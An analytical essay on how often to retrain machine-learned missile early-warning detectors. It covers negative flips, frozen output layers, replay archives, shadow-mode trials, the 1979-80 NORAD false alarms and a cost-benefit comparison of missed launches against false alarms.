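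Averaging several models can also reduce flips. Yan and colleagues averaged 16 small networks for each version, which cut flips in routine retraining to 1.7%. They considered this too computationally demanding for large commercial systems. A national warning system classifies far fewer objects, so it could probably handle the computation, though testers would have to check 16 sets of weights. The old version must also be an average, so engineers would need to plan for this before the first certification. *ELODI* (2022) trains a single model to imitate such an average. Ricci and colleagues found that it reduced flips from 9.2% to 7.6% when the number of categories doubled from 500 to 1,000.

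Testers cannot easily save time by examining only the cases where the model is uncertain. Yan and colleagues found that cases that flipped tended to have high uncertainty, but not consistently enough for a tester to identify them that way. Updates may also make a model easier to deceive. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which an updated model loses robustness that the old one had. A new version of a warning detector would therefore need testing against decoys and other deliberate tricks as well as ordinary launches.

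### Would a new output layer mean less retesting?

Freezing the extractor could speed up recertification. If it produces 512 features, adding a missile type might require only 512 new weights and one constant. Reviewers could then compare the files to confirm that nothing else had changed.

That comparison would not show that the old answers were unchanged. In the earlier example, suppose engineers freeze the extractor and type 4's output weights and train only the weights for type 11. With enough training, the new missile scores 8 for type 11 and 4.8 for type 4, so the classifier names it correctly. But the old type 4 missile now scores 6.4 for type 11 and still scores 6 for type 4. Every score from the certified version is unchanged, but the classifier now calls the old missile type 11 because it picks the highest score among the old and new types.

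Ricci and colleagues retrained only the output layer of a large pretrained image network, and 7% of cases flipped without any countermeasure (last row of the flips table). That update doubled the number of categories, so adding one missile type to ten would probably cause fewer flips. Wang and colleagues froze their feature extractor and the output weights for the old types, and added a small module at each update. When their final model misidentified ships of the earlier types, it often assigned them to types added later.

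Freezing does limit the possible errors. If all the old scores stay the same, a recording can only keep its old label or change to type 11. Testers could therefore run the new output on every archived recording and look for any now labeled type 11. They could concentrate on the old types that come closest to being mislabeled this way, and simulate more examples of those. If none of 2,000 old launches is labeled type 11, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of similar launches would be. For an old missile with only 20 recordings, the limit is about 14%.

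This shortcut works only if the old scores are fixed, and some methods described as frozen do not keep them fixed. *IncSAR* freezes its feature extractors after the first stage, but each update recalculates the output weights of every type from totals that include the new type's examples. The method in *P-SER* blends its added modules using shares that sum to one, and each update resets the shares. An old recording's features can therefore change even though the old modules and output weights have not.

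Adding a type can change the reported confidence even when the scores for the old types stay fixed. Suppose a recording scores 6 for type 4 and 2 for its nearest rival, which gives type 4 a probability of 98%. If the new type 11 scores 5 on the same recording, the probability falls to 72%. The label is still right, but a crew that treats anything below 90% as doubtful would handle the report differently.

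Engineers could add a gate that lets the new output overrule the old classifier only when the old classifier is unsure. Wang and colleagues use a similar check, which adjusts the scores only when the two leading answers are a ship and a reflector group and their probabilities differ by less than 0.15. A gate would protect the old classifier's confident answers, and a reviewer could verify that from a few lines of code. However, if the old classifier confidently labeled a new missile as type 4, the new output could not correct it.

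The larger reduction in retesting may come from separating launch detection from type identification. If one output decides whether there is a launch and another names the type, engineers can add a type on top of a frozen extractor without changing the launch decision. Testers could then keep the existing evidence on false alarms and missed detections after checking that the files match and that the new code does not interfere. They would still need to retest type identification and the early prediction of the impact point, which depends on the type until the engines stop.

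A frozen extractor can also miss what makes a new missile different. If engineers trained it only on liquid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, it may discard the details that distinguish a solid-fuelled one such as the Hwasong-18. They would then have to retrain the extractor, and the case for lighter testing would no longer hold.

Modular updates can probably narrow the retesting, though by less than the small size of the change suggests. Whether the certifying command would accept narrower tests is not public. Under the Air Force's surety manual, the small size of a change would do little to narrow the testing, because the Safety Center certifies each release as a whole, but the manual probably does not apply to warning software.

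### Keeping the old recordings

Class-incremental research usually assumes that old data are unavailable because of storage limits, privacy or missing permission. The US military has less reason to assume this. Testers replayed stored sensor data when they evaluated Block 10, the 2016 SBIRS ground release, so at least some recordings were kept. Retraining on all of them is the simplest protection against forgetting.

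Full replay does not prevent negative flips. Yan's team and Ricci's both tested doubling the number of categories from 500 to 1,000. They trained the new model on the full data for old and new categories, and 8% to 9% of cases still flipped. Full replay also leaves the new missile's recordings far outnumbered. With 3,000 old recordings and five new ones, a classifier that never named the new type could be 99.8% accurate. Engineers would have to give the new recordings extra weight in training, and too much weight would bring back the errors on lookalikes.

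An archive used for retraining needs to record which satellite made each recording and how that satellite was calibrated, particularly now that the last 1970s-era satellites have retired and new sensors are due. It also needs a history of the labels. If analysts decide a year later that they labeled a launch as the wrong missile, engineers must be able to find every version of the classifier trained on the wrong label. The certified baseline would have to identify the exact set of recordings used to train its weights, or nobody could repeat the training.

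The archive of stored examples has to be secure because a rival who obtained it would learn what US sensors can see, and someone who altered a few examples could corrupt every later version of the software that replayed them. Testers also have to keep their own secret launches out of the archive.

Storing only a selection of examples would reduce the amount of data to protect. However, iCaRL favours a set whose average is close to the average for the missile type, so it could leave out the unusual launches on which a flip is most likely, such as one that a satellite saw late through cloud.

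Some methods store condensed data instead. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) replays compact internal representations and needs no stored images, and Wang and colleagues kept only a prototype and a template for each type. Such summaries are smaller, but they depend on the extractor that produced them, so engineers who replace it need the original recordings to make new summaries. Reviewers would also have trouble checking a summary for a mislabelled launch. The Space Force has not said publicly whether it keeps its launch recordings in a form usable for retraining.

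## What running a new detector beside the certified one can prove

Archived data shows how an updated detector handles past launches. To see how it handles live data, the military can run it beside the certified detector on the same satellite feed. The military has done this with whole ground systems in trial periods, using the new system operationally while the old one kept running. In shadow mode, which is more cautious, the candidate processes live data but nobody acts on its output.

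Public accounts of past trials include dates and a few impressions, but no error rates. Outsiders can still work out the most that a trial of a given length could prove.

### The trials on record

The best-documented case is Block 10, the 2016 SBIRS ground release. DOT&E reported that the Air Force's operational test centre evaluated it on live, simulated and replayed data from 12 June to 30 August 2016, while the older ground system kept operating. Space Daily's *New SBIRS ground system enters into dedicated operational testing* (2016) reported that testers began at the main station in Colorado and moved to the backup station on 16 July. Each station therefore had only five or six weeks of the evaluation.

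The trial period, which lasted five months according to Faul's *SBIRS Block 10 overcomes hurdles to secure future ops at Buckley*, was longer than the evaluation. Los Angeles Air Force Base's *Command and control of SBIRS and DSP satellites successfully transferred* reports that the test centre drew on the evaluation, while Air Force Space Command drew on the trial period when it decided whether to accept the system. Both also used results from an earlier round of joint testing.

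GEO-1, the first SBIRS geostationary satellite, had trials of 61 days in autumn 2012 and 32 days in spring 2013. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2013) called the data quality in the 2012 trial outstanding, but the satellite went back to developmental testing because a known, sporadic spacecraft fault had recurred.

Intermittent faults like this are a good reason for long trials. If a fault appears at random about once a month, a two-week test, the length of GEO-1's formal evaluation, has a 37% chance of catching it, while a 61-day trial has an 87% chance.

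Less is public about two trials that ended in April 2024. SatNews reported that the Space Force had completed a trial of Baseline Release 23-1, which moved old SBIRS programs onto new computers, but did not say how long it took. FORGE's framework also went through a trial with real events. SatNews' *SSC achieves operational acceptance of OPIR Battlespace Awareness Center OBAC on FORGE* (2024) reports that it performed "in family with the legacy system", a phrase engineers use for results within the range of earlier ones. The announcement does not say how wide that range was.

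### What each arrangement shows about the crew

A trial period tests people as well as software. According to SatNews, GEO-1's 2012 trial was due to put live data from the satellite's scanning sensor into operational networks for the first time, so commanders outside the test would receive it. In June 2016 the squadron at Buckley moved its warning mission onto the Block 10 operations floor, and early in the changeover it ran two floors at once. Faul describes the workload as tremendous. The squadron went from five crews on eight-hour shifts to four crews on twelve-hour shifts while learning a new system.

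Running a candidate detector in shadow mode shows whether it crashes, runs late or disagrees with the certified detector. It doesn't show how the candidate would affect the crew's work, because the crew never sees its output.

Trials can also give a misleading picture of how well the crew will perform. People running two floors are more stretched than they will be later, so they may make more mistakes. But they may also do better than they would with the new system alone, because they can check a doubtful report against a trusted one. Running both systems also puts the live mission at some risk. In its fiscal 2020 budget request, the U.S. Air Force planned to time the introduction of Block 20 to minimise "concurrency risks" to current warning operations.

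In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at a Singapore hospital made their decisions about surgical patients as usual before they could ask the chatbot. They then recorded whether it agreed with the senior doctor they had consulted. A warning crew could similarly send its report based on the certified detector and then look at the candidate detector's report. This would show which of the candidate's reports the crew found believable, but not what the crew would do with them during an alert, with minutes to decide and no earlier answer to compare.

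### How long a clean record has to be

If false alarms occur at random at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *T* years is e^(−rT). When *r* is 3/*T*, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, so *T* years without a false alarm gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of about 3/*T* a year.

| Period | Length | Upper limit on false alarms if the record is clean |
|---|---|---|
| GEO-1, 2013 trial | 32 days | 34 a year |
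| GEO-1, 2012 trial | 61 days | 18 a year |
| Block 10 evaluation | 79 days | 14 a year |
| Block 20 evaluation | 95 days | 12 a year |
| Block 10 trial | About 5 months | 7 a year |
| Hypothetical | 1 year | 3 a year |
| Hypothetical | 30 years | 1 in 10 years |

No public information shows whether any of the real parallel runs was free of false alarms. Even if they all were, none was long enough to come close to showing that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in ten years. Showing that takes 30 years without a false alarm, or about 47 years if there is one.

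The test can also fail good detectors. A detector that averaged one false alarm every 30 years would have a third of the false alarm rate the requirement allows, but it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 30 years without one.

The formula assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful for false alarms caused by sunlight. The glint behind Petrov's alarm depended on the positions of the sun, the clouds and the satellite, and the sun's position changes with the season. Block 10's formal evaluation ended in August. The longer trial included the autumn, but neither covered a winter or a spring.

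Trials measure small, frequent errors much better than rare, serious ones. At the rates that Hart and Goldwater reported for 1979 and early 1980, a 79-day trial would contain about 535 routine reviews, 21 evaluations of possible threats and probably no threat assessment conference. Testers would easily notice if a new detector raised the number of routine reviews by a fifth, but they would learn almost nothing directly about the conferences.

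Evaluators could try to estimate the rate of serious false alarms from more common events, for example by counting how many harmless hot spots came close to the reporting threshold. This works if serious false alarms are extreme versions of ordinary ones. It fails if they have a separate cause, such as the faulty chip behind the June 1980 alarms.

### Applying the rule to launches

The same reasoning works for missed launches, with the number of launches in place of years. If a detector catches all of *n* launches, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/*n* of similar ones. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is noticeably lower than 3/*n* when *n* is small.

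The most optimistic value for *n* comes from Futurism's *Tracking Missiles*, which quotes Lockheed Martin executive Tom McCormick as saying that more than 1,000 ballistic missiles are launched worldwide each year. Lockheed Martin builds the SBIRS satellites, so this is a supplier's figure, and most of those missiles were presumably short-range. At 1,000 launches a year, a 79-day trial would include about 216, and a detector that caught them all would probably miss fewer than 1.4% of launches of the same kinds.

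A trial provides far less evidence about a particular new missile. North Korea has recently tested about four intercontinental missiles a year, so there is a 42% chance that a 79-day trial would include none.

| Intercontinental launches, all detected | Time needed at four a year | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 95% |
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 29 | 7 years | 10% |
| 299 | 75 years | 1% |

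Even 216 launches may provide less evidence than they seem to. If an army fires 40 copies of the same rocket from one place on one clear night, the detector has passed closer to one test than 40. All of these limits also assume that testers know about every launch. In shadow mode, testers learn of most launches from the certified detector, so they may never count a launch that both versions missed.

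### Counting disagreements

Testers can get more out of a short run by comparing the two versions event by event. To find out which is better, they only need to investigate the events on which the versions disagree. Suppose there are 20 of these, and analysts find that the candidate was right on 15. If the two versions were equally good, the candidate would be right on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Engineers can examine each of the five events it got wrong, which are called negative flips.

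A trial of two or three months should include hundreds of non-missile events on which to compare the two detectors. SBIRS provides data on thousands of such events a year, including explosions, fires and plane crashes, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Crediting the candidate with the old version's record wherever the two agree still leaves a high limit on the candidate's false alarm rate. The candidate's false alarms consist of those it shares with the old version and those it raises alone. If the old version ran for 1,000 days without a false alarm, the shared ones probably occur less than 1.1 times a year. But a clean 79-day run only limits those the candidate raises alone to 14 a year, so the total could still be about 15.

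Running two versions side by side can prove more when the update isn't meant to change the answers. For Baseline Release 23-1, for example, engineers could in principle compare the internal scores as well as the final reports. If the two versions' scores never differ by more than 0.01 across millions of hot spots, only a hot spot within 0.01 of the threshold could get a different result. Retraining is supposed to change the scores, so a retrained detector can't pass this test.

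Disagreements can also give a rough estimate of how many launches both versions missed. Suppose both catch 198 launches, the old version alone catches 2 and the candidate alone catches 8. If their misses are independent, the expected number that neither caught is 2 × 8 ÷ 198, or less than 0.1. However, two versions trained largely on the same recordings will tend to miss the same dim missiles. Both could miss ten launches of a new type, and the estimate would not change. Comparing a detector with a radar would give a better estimate because the radar has different blind spots.

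### What playback and simulation add

Replaying stored data can test a detector faster than live operation. Computers running at ten times normal speed would get through 1,000 days of data in 100 days, and if the detector raised no false alarms, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would fall to about 1.1 a year. SBIRS geostationary data go back only to 2011, when GEO-1 launched. If the military kept everything, a test on fifteen years of that data with no false alarms would lower the limit to about one in five years. Data from the retired Defense Support Program satellites go back further, but those sensors produced a different kind of image.

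This comparison only works with continuous recordings. DOT&E describes Block 10's testers playing back "previously recorded events". A library of events helps check detection and type identification, but it leaves out the quiet periods when a new detector might raise an alarm over something the old one ignored. The military does not publish how much continuous data it stores.

A recording also doesn't change in response to the software. If the new version would have pointed a satellite's staring sensor somewhere else, or a second earlier, the recording doesn't contain what the sensor would have seen. Playback is also a fair test only if engineers kept the recordings out of the new version's training data.

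Simulation can supply events that nobody has recorded. Before GEO-1's trial, its certification lead told SatNews that a test had compressed "nearly 10 years worth of simulated operational use" into two months. By the 3/*T* rule, ten clean years would imply fewer than one false alarm in about three years. But a simulation contains only the kinds of problems someone thought to include. It can show whether software copes with heavy use, but it does not age a real spacecraft, and a sporadic fault in the spacecraft itself delayed GEO-1.

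Running more simulations can't correct a mistake in the simulator. Suppose a detector catches all of 2,000 simulated launches of a new missile, which limits its miss rate to 0.15% if the simulation is right. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance that analysts made the simulated missile much too bright, in which case the detector would miss half of the real ones. The expected miss rate is then at least 5%, and another 100,000 simulated launches would not reduce it. For Block 10, DOT&E described the simulations as accredited, meaning that officials had formally accepted them for that purpose. Accreditation helps, but it depends on what intelligence analysts know about the missile.

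### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have published far more about shadow mode than the military has, though hospitals usually call it a silent trial. One recent review counted 75 such evaluations in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials on pathology slides.

Shadow-mode trials find problems that tests on archived data miss. A medical imaging model may do well on curated archive images and then fail in a hospital because an image never arrives or the result comes too late. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that live cases include the real mix of patients and variation in how staff take the images. A warning detector would face similar problems with dropped satellite links, delayed data and new sensors, and shadow mode would be a good way to find them.

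The limits of silent trials also apply here. In a study of chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team hid the software's output from radiologists and clinicians. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, but it also meant the study could not measure how strong that bias would be once radiologists saw the output. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that asking people to respond to the tool is the feature of an evaluation that can predict success in real use. By that standard, a silent trial omits the most informative part of an evaluation, which is how people respond to the tool.

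*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which proposes a phased plan for introducing medical AI, also argues that a successful silent phase does not by itself justify switching a system on. Between the silent phase and routine use, the plan adds a study in which clinicians use the tool but keep the authority to decide. This study resembles the advisory stage in a staged plan for warning software.

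Medicine has no settled protocol for the military to copy when it comes to silent trials, in which a new tool runs on live cases without affecting decisions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that the silent phase "remains conceptually unsettled". Direct evidence from live use was limited and came mostly from radiology and rich countries. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write guidance for silent trials, wants them to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

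### The attack that no trial contains

No parallel run has included a large nuclear attack, the event the system is built to report. The nearest real data come from regional wars. SBIRS detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles fired at US personnel in Iraq in January 2020, according to CSIS, and Iran fired much larger salvos at Israel in 2024 and 2025. Those missiles had shorter ranges, and their launches did not threaten North America.

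The detector would almost certainly notice hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but it could miscount them, misidentify their types or fall behind in processing the data. Plumes from neighbouring silos might overlap in the sensor's view, and an attacker might blind or destroy some of the satellites beforehand.

Testers can partly simulate many simultaneous launches by overlaying recordings of single launches and running both detectors on the result. This would show whether the new detector slows down or loses track sooner than the certified one. The test assumes that real plumes, smoke and cloud would combine in the same way as the overlaid recordings.

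Even a side-by-side trial could easily miss some faults in the software that receives the detector's reports. For example, the flaw that let NORAD's subsystems discard confirming messages mattered only when several sensors reported the same threat. A trial on ordinary days would rarely run that code.

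## False alarms from updates against launches missed by old detectors

Retraining a detector could cause new false alarms, but keeping the old one could mean missing a missile that a retrained one would have caught. A commander deciding how often to update the software has to weigh these risks against each other. Investigators have published a good deal about false alarms but very little about missed launches.

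### What caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD was bringing its 427M computers into service during these two years, so the period's alarms can help show whether changing a warning system causes harm. Audits and declassified memos describe eight events, four of which happened during tests.

| Date | What happened | Cause | Part played by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | An Oregon radar reported a submarine missile | Disputed, possibly an object falling from orbit | None |
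| 9 November 1979 | NORAD's display showed a mass attack | Simulated data reached the live system | Engineers were testing the 427M |
| 5 March 1980 | A new California radar reported a simulated target as real | A software fault | The radar was being verified before entering service |
| 6 March 1980 | A satellite station in Australia sent test data as real | An operator set a switch wrongly | The 427M was under test |
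| 15 March 1980 | Officers assessed a Soviet training launch as a possible threat | The predicted impact area included North America | None |
| 28 May and 3 June 1980 | Command posts received false missile counts | A faulty chip | None |
| 6 June 1980 | The false counts returned | The same chip | Engineers were trying to reproduce the fault |

Press reports blamed the November alarm on somebody loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls that a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing the 427M when its output somehow passed to the regular warning display. The output stayed in the live system for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but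 did not get the money.

Investigators never worked out how the data crossed over. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of work had not reproduced the failure, and that it might have been a human error, a computer error or both. Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in July that NORAD could not get the chip suspected in the June fault to fail again, although Hart and Goldwater wrote that engineers had reproduced the false data on 6 June. If a plan for staged updates relies on the old detector until engineers find the cause of a fault, some faults would delay the switch to the new one indefinitely.

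The event of 5 March is the closest of the eight to a bad software update. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. Two simulations had run correctly that day before the fault appeared in the next one. No forces reacted, because the radar was not yet in service and a general was watching the test. On 6 March, NORAD had also told everyone involved three days in advance and switched on warning lights in its command centre.

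Keeping an old detector does not guarantee a low rate of false alarms, and the October 1979 alarm may have come from a detector that was too old. GAO attributed that alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit, as did Hart and Goldwater. But Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, wrote two days after the event that further investigation had made a falling object look "less probable", and that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. He called the radar an old system that a newer type would replace. The Air Force's inspector general, whom GAO quoted, classed this type of radar as a failed acquisition.

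The March 1980 launch shows how poor identification can turn a harmless event into a grave one. Hart and Goldwater identified the missiles as SS-N-6s, which published estimates give a range of about 3,000 kilometres at most. Oregon is more than 6,000 kilometres from the Kuril Islands, so software that had confidently identified the type could have ruled out Oregon, though not the western end of Alaska. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the president's airborne command post had begun to taxi before the conference ended.

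Neither freezing nor updating the detector would have prevented the June 1980 alarms. The chip that caused them was in equipment that turned NORAD's assessments into messages after the software had analysed the data. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980.

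None of the eight events involved an approved new detector raising a false alarm in service because its decision rule had changed. This supports keeping tests away from the live system more than leaving the software unchanged. But it offers little reassurance about retraining, because these systems were not learned detectors.

### Which remedies would stop a bad retrained detector

After the November alarm, NORAD built a $16 million test facility outside Cheyenne Mountain, with computers equivalent to the 427M. Engineers could develop software there and deliberately overload it without touching the live system. Hart and Goldwater reported that the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. After the June alarms, NORAD changed how it prepared, checked and released messages.

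| Remedy | What it was meant to stop | Would it stop a bad retrained detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test facility | Test data entering the live system | Partly. Engineers could find faults there, but only in cases they had recorded or simulated |
| Programs that trace each message through its preparation | Corruption between NORAD's assessment and the outgoing message | No |
| A new format for the messages that test communication lines | A blank attack message filling up with false numbers | No |
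| A display of outgoing messages, which NORAD's commander must release | Other command posts seeing an attack that NORAD does not | Only if the report looks implausible |
| Comparing NORAD's report with direct sensor data | Bomber crews reacting to a fault at NORAD | Only if another sensor disagrees |

The message checks would confirm that NORAD had sent its assessment accurately, even if the assessment was wrong.

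Comparing NORAD's report with direct sensor data has a similar weakness. It works when the fault is in NORAD's computers, as it was in June 1980. But if a satellite ground station runs the faulty detector before sending data to the command posts, the same false report will reach them both directly and through NORAD. The two displays would agree because they showed the same error, though officers could still check the radars.

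Officials were sometimes too confident about these fixes. Brown's report, which Odom and colleagues forwarded to Carter in November 1979, said that a ban on connecting the test computer without advance coordination had eliminated the chance of a recurrence. Less than four months later, test data twice went out as real, but NORAD quickly contained both errors. In 1985 Bowsher told Congress that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier alarms but that false events "have not stopped".

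All of these remedies guard against false alarms, but one could make a missed detection worse. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records a new rule that the bomber force would not respond until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or direct sensor data arrived. If an outdated infrared detector missed a launch, the direct satellite display would be blank and NORAD's confidence might also be low, so the crews would wait for the radars.

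### The record of missed launches

In 1980 Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missed launches and irrelevant detections "a continuing problem". But neither their report nor GAO's 1981 audit describes the system missing a launch or misidentifying a missile because its software was old. Both investigations concerned false alerts, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such failures occurred.

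Missed launches would probably stay out of the public record even if they were common. During the false alarm of November 1979, fighters took off, and newspapers reported the alarm within days. A missed test missile would trigger no response, and testers who learned of the miss later would have good reason to keep it secret, because other states could learn from the news which missile to copy.

The best-known case of a missile getting through because a software fix came too late is from missile defence. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 US soldiers. The Patriot's designers had intended it mainly for use against aircraft and had not expected it to run for days without a restart. As the system ran, a small timing error grew until the software was searching the wrong part of the sky. Engineers had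 already written a correction, but it did not reach Dhahran until the next day.

The Patriot error was in the code from the start and appeared when the army used the system in a new way, so the case is a better example of the harm from a delayed fix than of a detector going out of date.

### When an update is worth the risk

An update reduces expected losses when

a × m × L(miss) > f × L(false alarm)

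The symbols need exact meanings, because it is easy to count the wrong losses:

- *a* is the yearly chance of an attack that uses the new missile.
- *m* is how much the update lowers the chance of missing that attack.
- *f* is the added yearly chance of a grave false alarm, meaning one that brings in senior commanders.
- *L(miss)* is the extra loss that results from missing the attack or reporting it late. The warheads do most of their damage either way, so this covers only what a timely warning would have saved.
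- *L(false alarm)* is the average loss from a grave false alarm. Nearly all such alarms end harmlessly, so it is roughly the chance that one leads to a mistaken launch multiplied by the loss from the war that follows.

All the values below are illustrative. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack, *a*, is one in 1,000 and the update lowers the chance of a miss by *m*, ten percentage points. Then *a* × *m* is one in 10,000 a year. If a miss and a grave false alarm were equally harmful, the update would be worthwhile only if it added less than one grave false alarm in 10,000 years. If a miss were 100 times as harmful, the limit would be one in 100 years. If the update then lowered the chance of a miss by only one point, the limit would be one in 1,000 years. A trial of a few months cannot show that a detector meets any of these limits.

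The historical record gives only a loose upper bound on *a*. No state has attacked North America with missiles since early-warning radars began operating around 1960. By the 3/*T* rule, 66 years without an attack imply that *a* is probably below about 4.5% per year. The true value could be a thousand times smaller, and the tolerable *f* would then shrink by the same factor.

The value of *m* depends on the size of the attack. Suppose the old detector misses 20% of launches of a new missile and the retrained one misses 5%. For a one-missile attack, *m* is 15 points. For a three-missile attack, the chance of missing all three falls from 0.8% to about 0.01% if the misses are independent, so *m* is only 0.8 points. If the missile were too dim, the misses would not be fully independent, and *m* would lie between 0.8 and 15 points. A second sensor lowers *m* further if either sensor's report is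 enough, and lowers *f* if both have to agree.

Updating warning software for a new missile matters most against a small attack by a state such as North Korea and least against a large Russian attack.

The conference counts from 1979 and 1980 allow a rough estimate of *f*. Officers held about 3,850 missile display conferences in eighteen months, and one mistaken sensor detection, on 3 October 1979, led to a threat assessment conference. If a retrained detector caused 100 extra display conferences a year and the same proportion escalated, it would add one grave false alarm about every 38 years. With *a* × *m* at one in 10,000, the update would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 260 times as bad as a grave false alarm. This estimate is based on one event and could easily be wrong by a factor of five, and today's conference procedures may filter out more or fewer mistakes.

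An update can also reduce false alarms, which makes *f* negative. The update is then worthwhile, without further calculation, as long as the new detector misses no more launches than the old one. Engineers can sometimes meet both conditions by raising the new detector's threshold.

### Launching before impact

The losses in the formula depend on what a state plans to do when it receives a warning. Under a policy of launching on warning, leaders fire their missiles before the enemy's warheads land, because missiles in fixed silos might not survive. Missing an enemy launch then causes an extremely large loss, since the silo missiles could be destroyed before anybody orders them fired. A false alarm is also most dangerous under this policy, since leaders have only minutes to reject it and cannot wait for a nuclear explosion to confirm the warning.

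If leaders are willing to wait for an explosion before retaliating, false alarms and missed launches both do less harm. Submarines at sea can fire later. But warning would still help bombers take off and leaders reach safety, so a missed launch would do some harm.

The next table shows the yearly benefit and harm of an update assumed to add one grave false alarm in 100 years. Both are in millionths of a nuclear war, with the loss from a full nuclear war counted as 1. The value of *a* is still one in 1,000, and *m* is still ten points.

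| Policy | L(miss) | L(false alarm) | Yearly gain from updating | Yearly cost | Largest *f* at which updating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must fire before impact | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 | One in 200 years |
| Can wait, but warning saves bombers and leaders | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 | 1 | One in 10 years |
| Can wait, and warning saves little | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 | One in 1,000 years |

Giving up launch on warning can strengthen or weaken the case for updating, depending on which loss falls further. Updating becomes clearly worthwhile in the second row but not in the third. In both cases the policy reduces the loss from a wrong choice, from 50 millionths of a nuclear war a year in the first row to 9 in the second and 0.9 in the third.

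The values can also change within weeks. In a crisis, an attack becomes more likely, but leaders are also more likely to believe a false alarm. If both probabilities rise a hundredfold, the comparison favors the same choice, but the expected harm on both sides is a hundred times greater. A detector released a week before the crisis would have almost no operating record when a false alarm was most dangerous. This is a reason to avoid releasing new detectors when tension is rising, unless the old one is known to miss the missile in question.

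The formula also treats the chance of attack as fixed. A rival that learned the warning system missed its new missile might be more willing to attack. In the example, raising *a* from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000 would add 100 millionths of a nuclear war a year, more than the gain from updating in any row of the table. This is another reason to keep such weaknesses secret.

### What the risk models cover

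In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack. They used fault trees, which break an outcome down into the events that lead to it, and Poisson processes, which treat alarms as arriving at random at an average rate. In such a model, the yearly risk of mistaken war is the rate of serious alarms multiplied by the chance that one passes every later check and ends in a launch. An update changes the rate of alarms, while launch policy and decision time change the chance that an alarm leads to a launch.

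That second chance is very hard to measure. None of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted led to a launch, but that record is consistent with a true chance as high as 53%. A longer record would narrow the range, but Barrett and colleagues note in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* that there is little public data on how often such conferences happen.

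In their model, giving leaders more time to judge whether a submarine attack is real and lowering the alert level part of the time each reduced the risk of inadvertent war, according to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The institute says further analysis is needed before recommending either measure, because they could affect other risks, including deliberate nuclear war. A missed detection is one of those other risks, so the model can supply *f* × *L(false alarm)* but not the other side of the inequality.

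### Ranking the two dangers

People who give priority to preventing false alarms can point out that grave ones have happened repeatedly, while the United States has never suffered a nuclear attack. In November 1979 Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. According to Robert Gates's account, reproduced by the National Security Archive, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. NORAD officers later said they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, but Brzezinski had not yet been told this when he was preparing to call the president.

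Reversible precautions may also be dangerous if the other side sees them. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start their own, and an official would not rule it out.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping hundreds of weapons ready for rapid launch greatly raises the risk of a mistaken attack, "with no appreciable benefits to national security". Common Dreams (2015) reported a similar appeal by US and Russian generals, who called launch on warning "a relic of Cold War strategy" and argued that giving it up would not weaken deterrence, because both countries have forces designed to survive a first strike and retaliate. If they are right, *L(miss)* is small, and there is little reason to accept extra false alarms from a hurried update.

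The argument for giving priority to avoiding missed launches is that an attack would leave little time to respond. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, which made the minutes before they landed especially valuable. They called it prudent to send bomber crews to their aircraft on a false warning, because crews who waited for certainty might not escape. Bowsher told Congress that warning was critical to the leaders' decisions, the survival of US forces and the assurance of retaliation. On this view, it is better to waste some fuel and give people a bad night than to miss an attack and possibly lose the ability to respond.

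That argument is strongest for reversible steps. In deciding whether to start bomber engines, *L(false alarm)* is small and *L(miss)* is large, so a sensitive, frequently updated detector makes sense. An order to fire missiles cannot be recalled, so *L(false alarm)* is far larger. The military could in principle let a newly retrained detector trigger reversible steps but require support from the long-serving version or a radar for anything further. This would be a version of the staged plan in which a detector's authority grows with its record. It would not help against a missile that only the new detector picks up and that lands before the radars report it.
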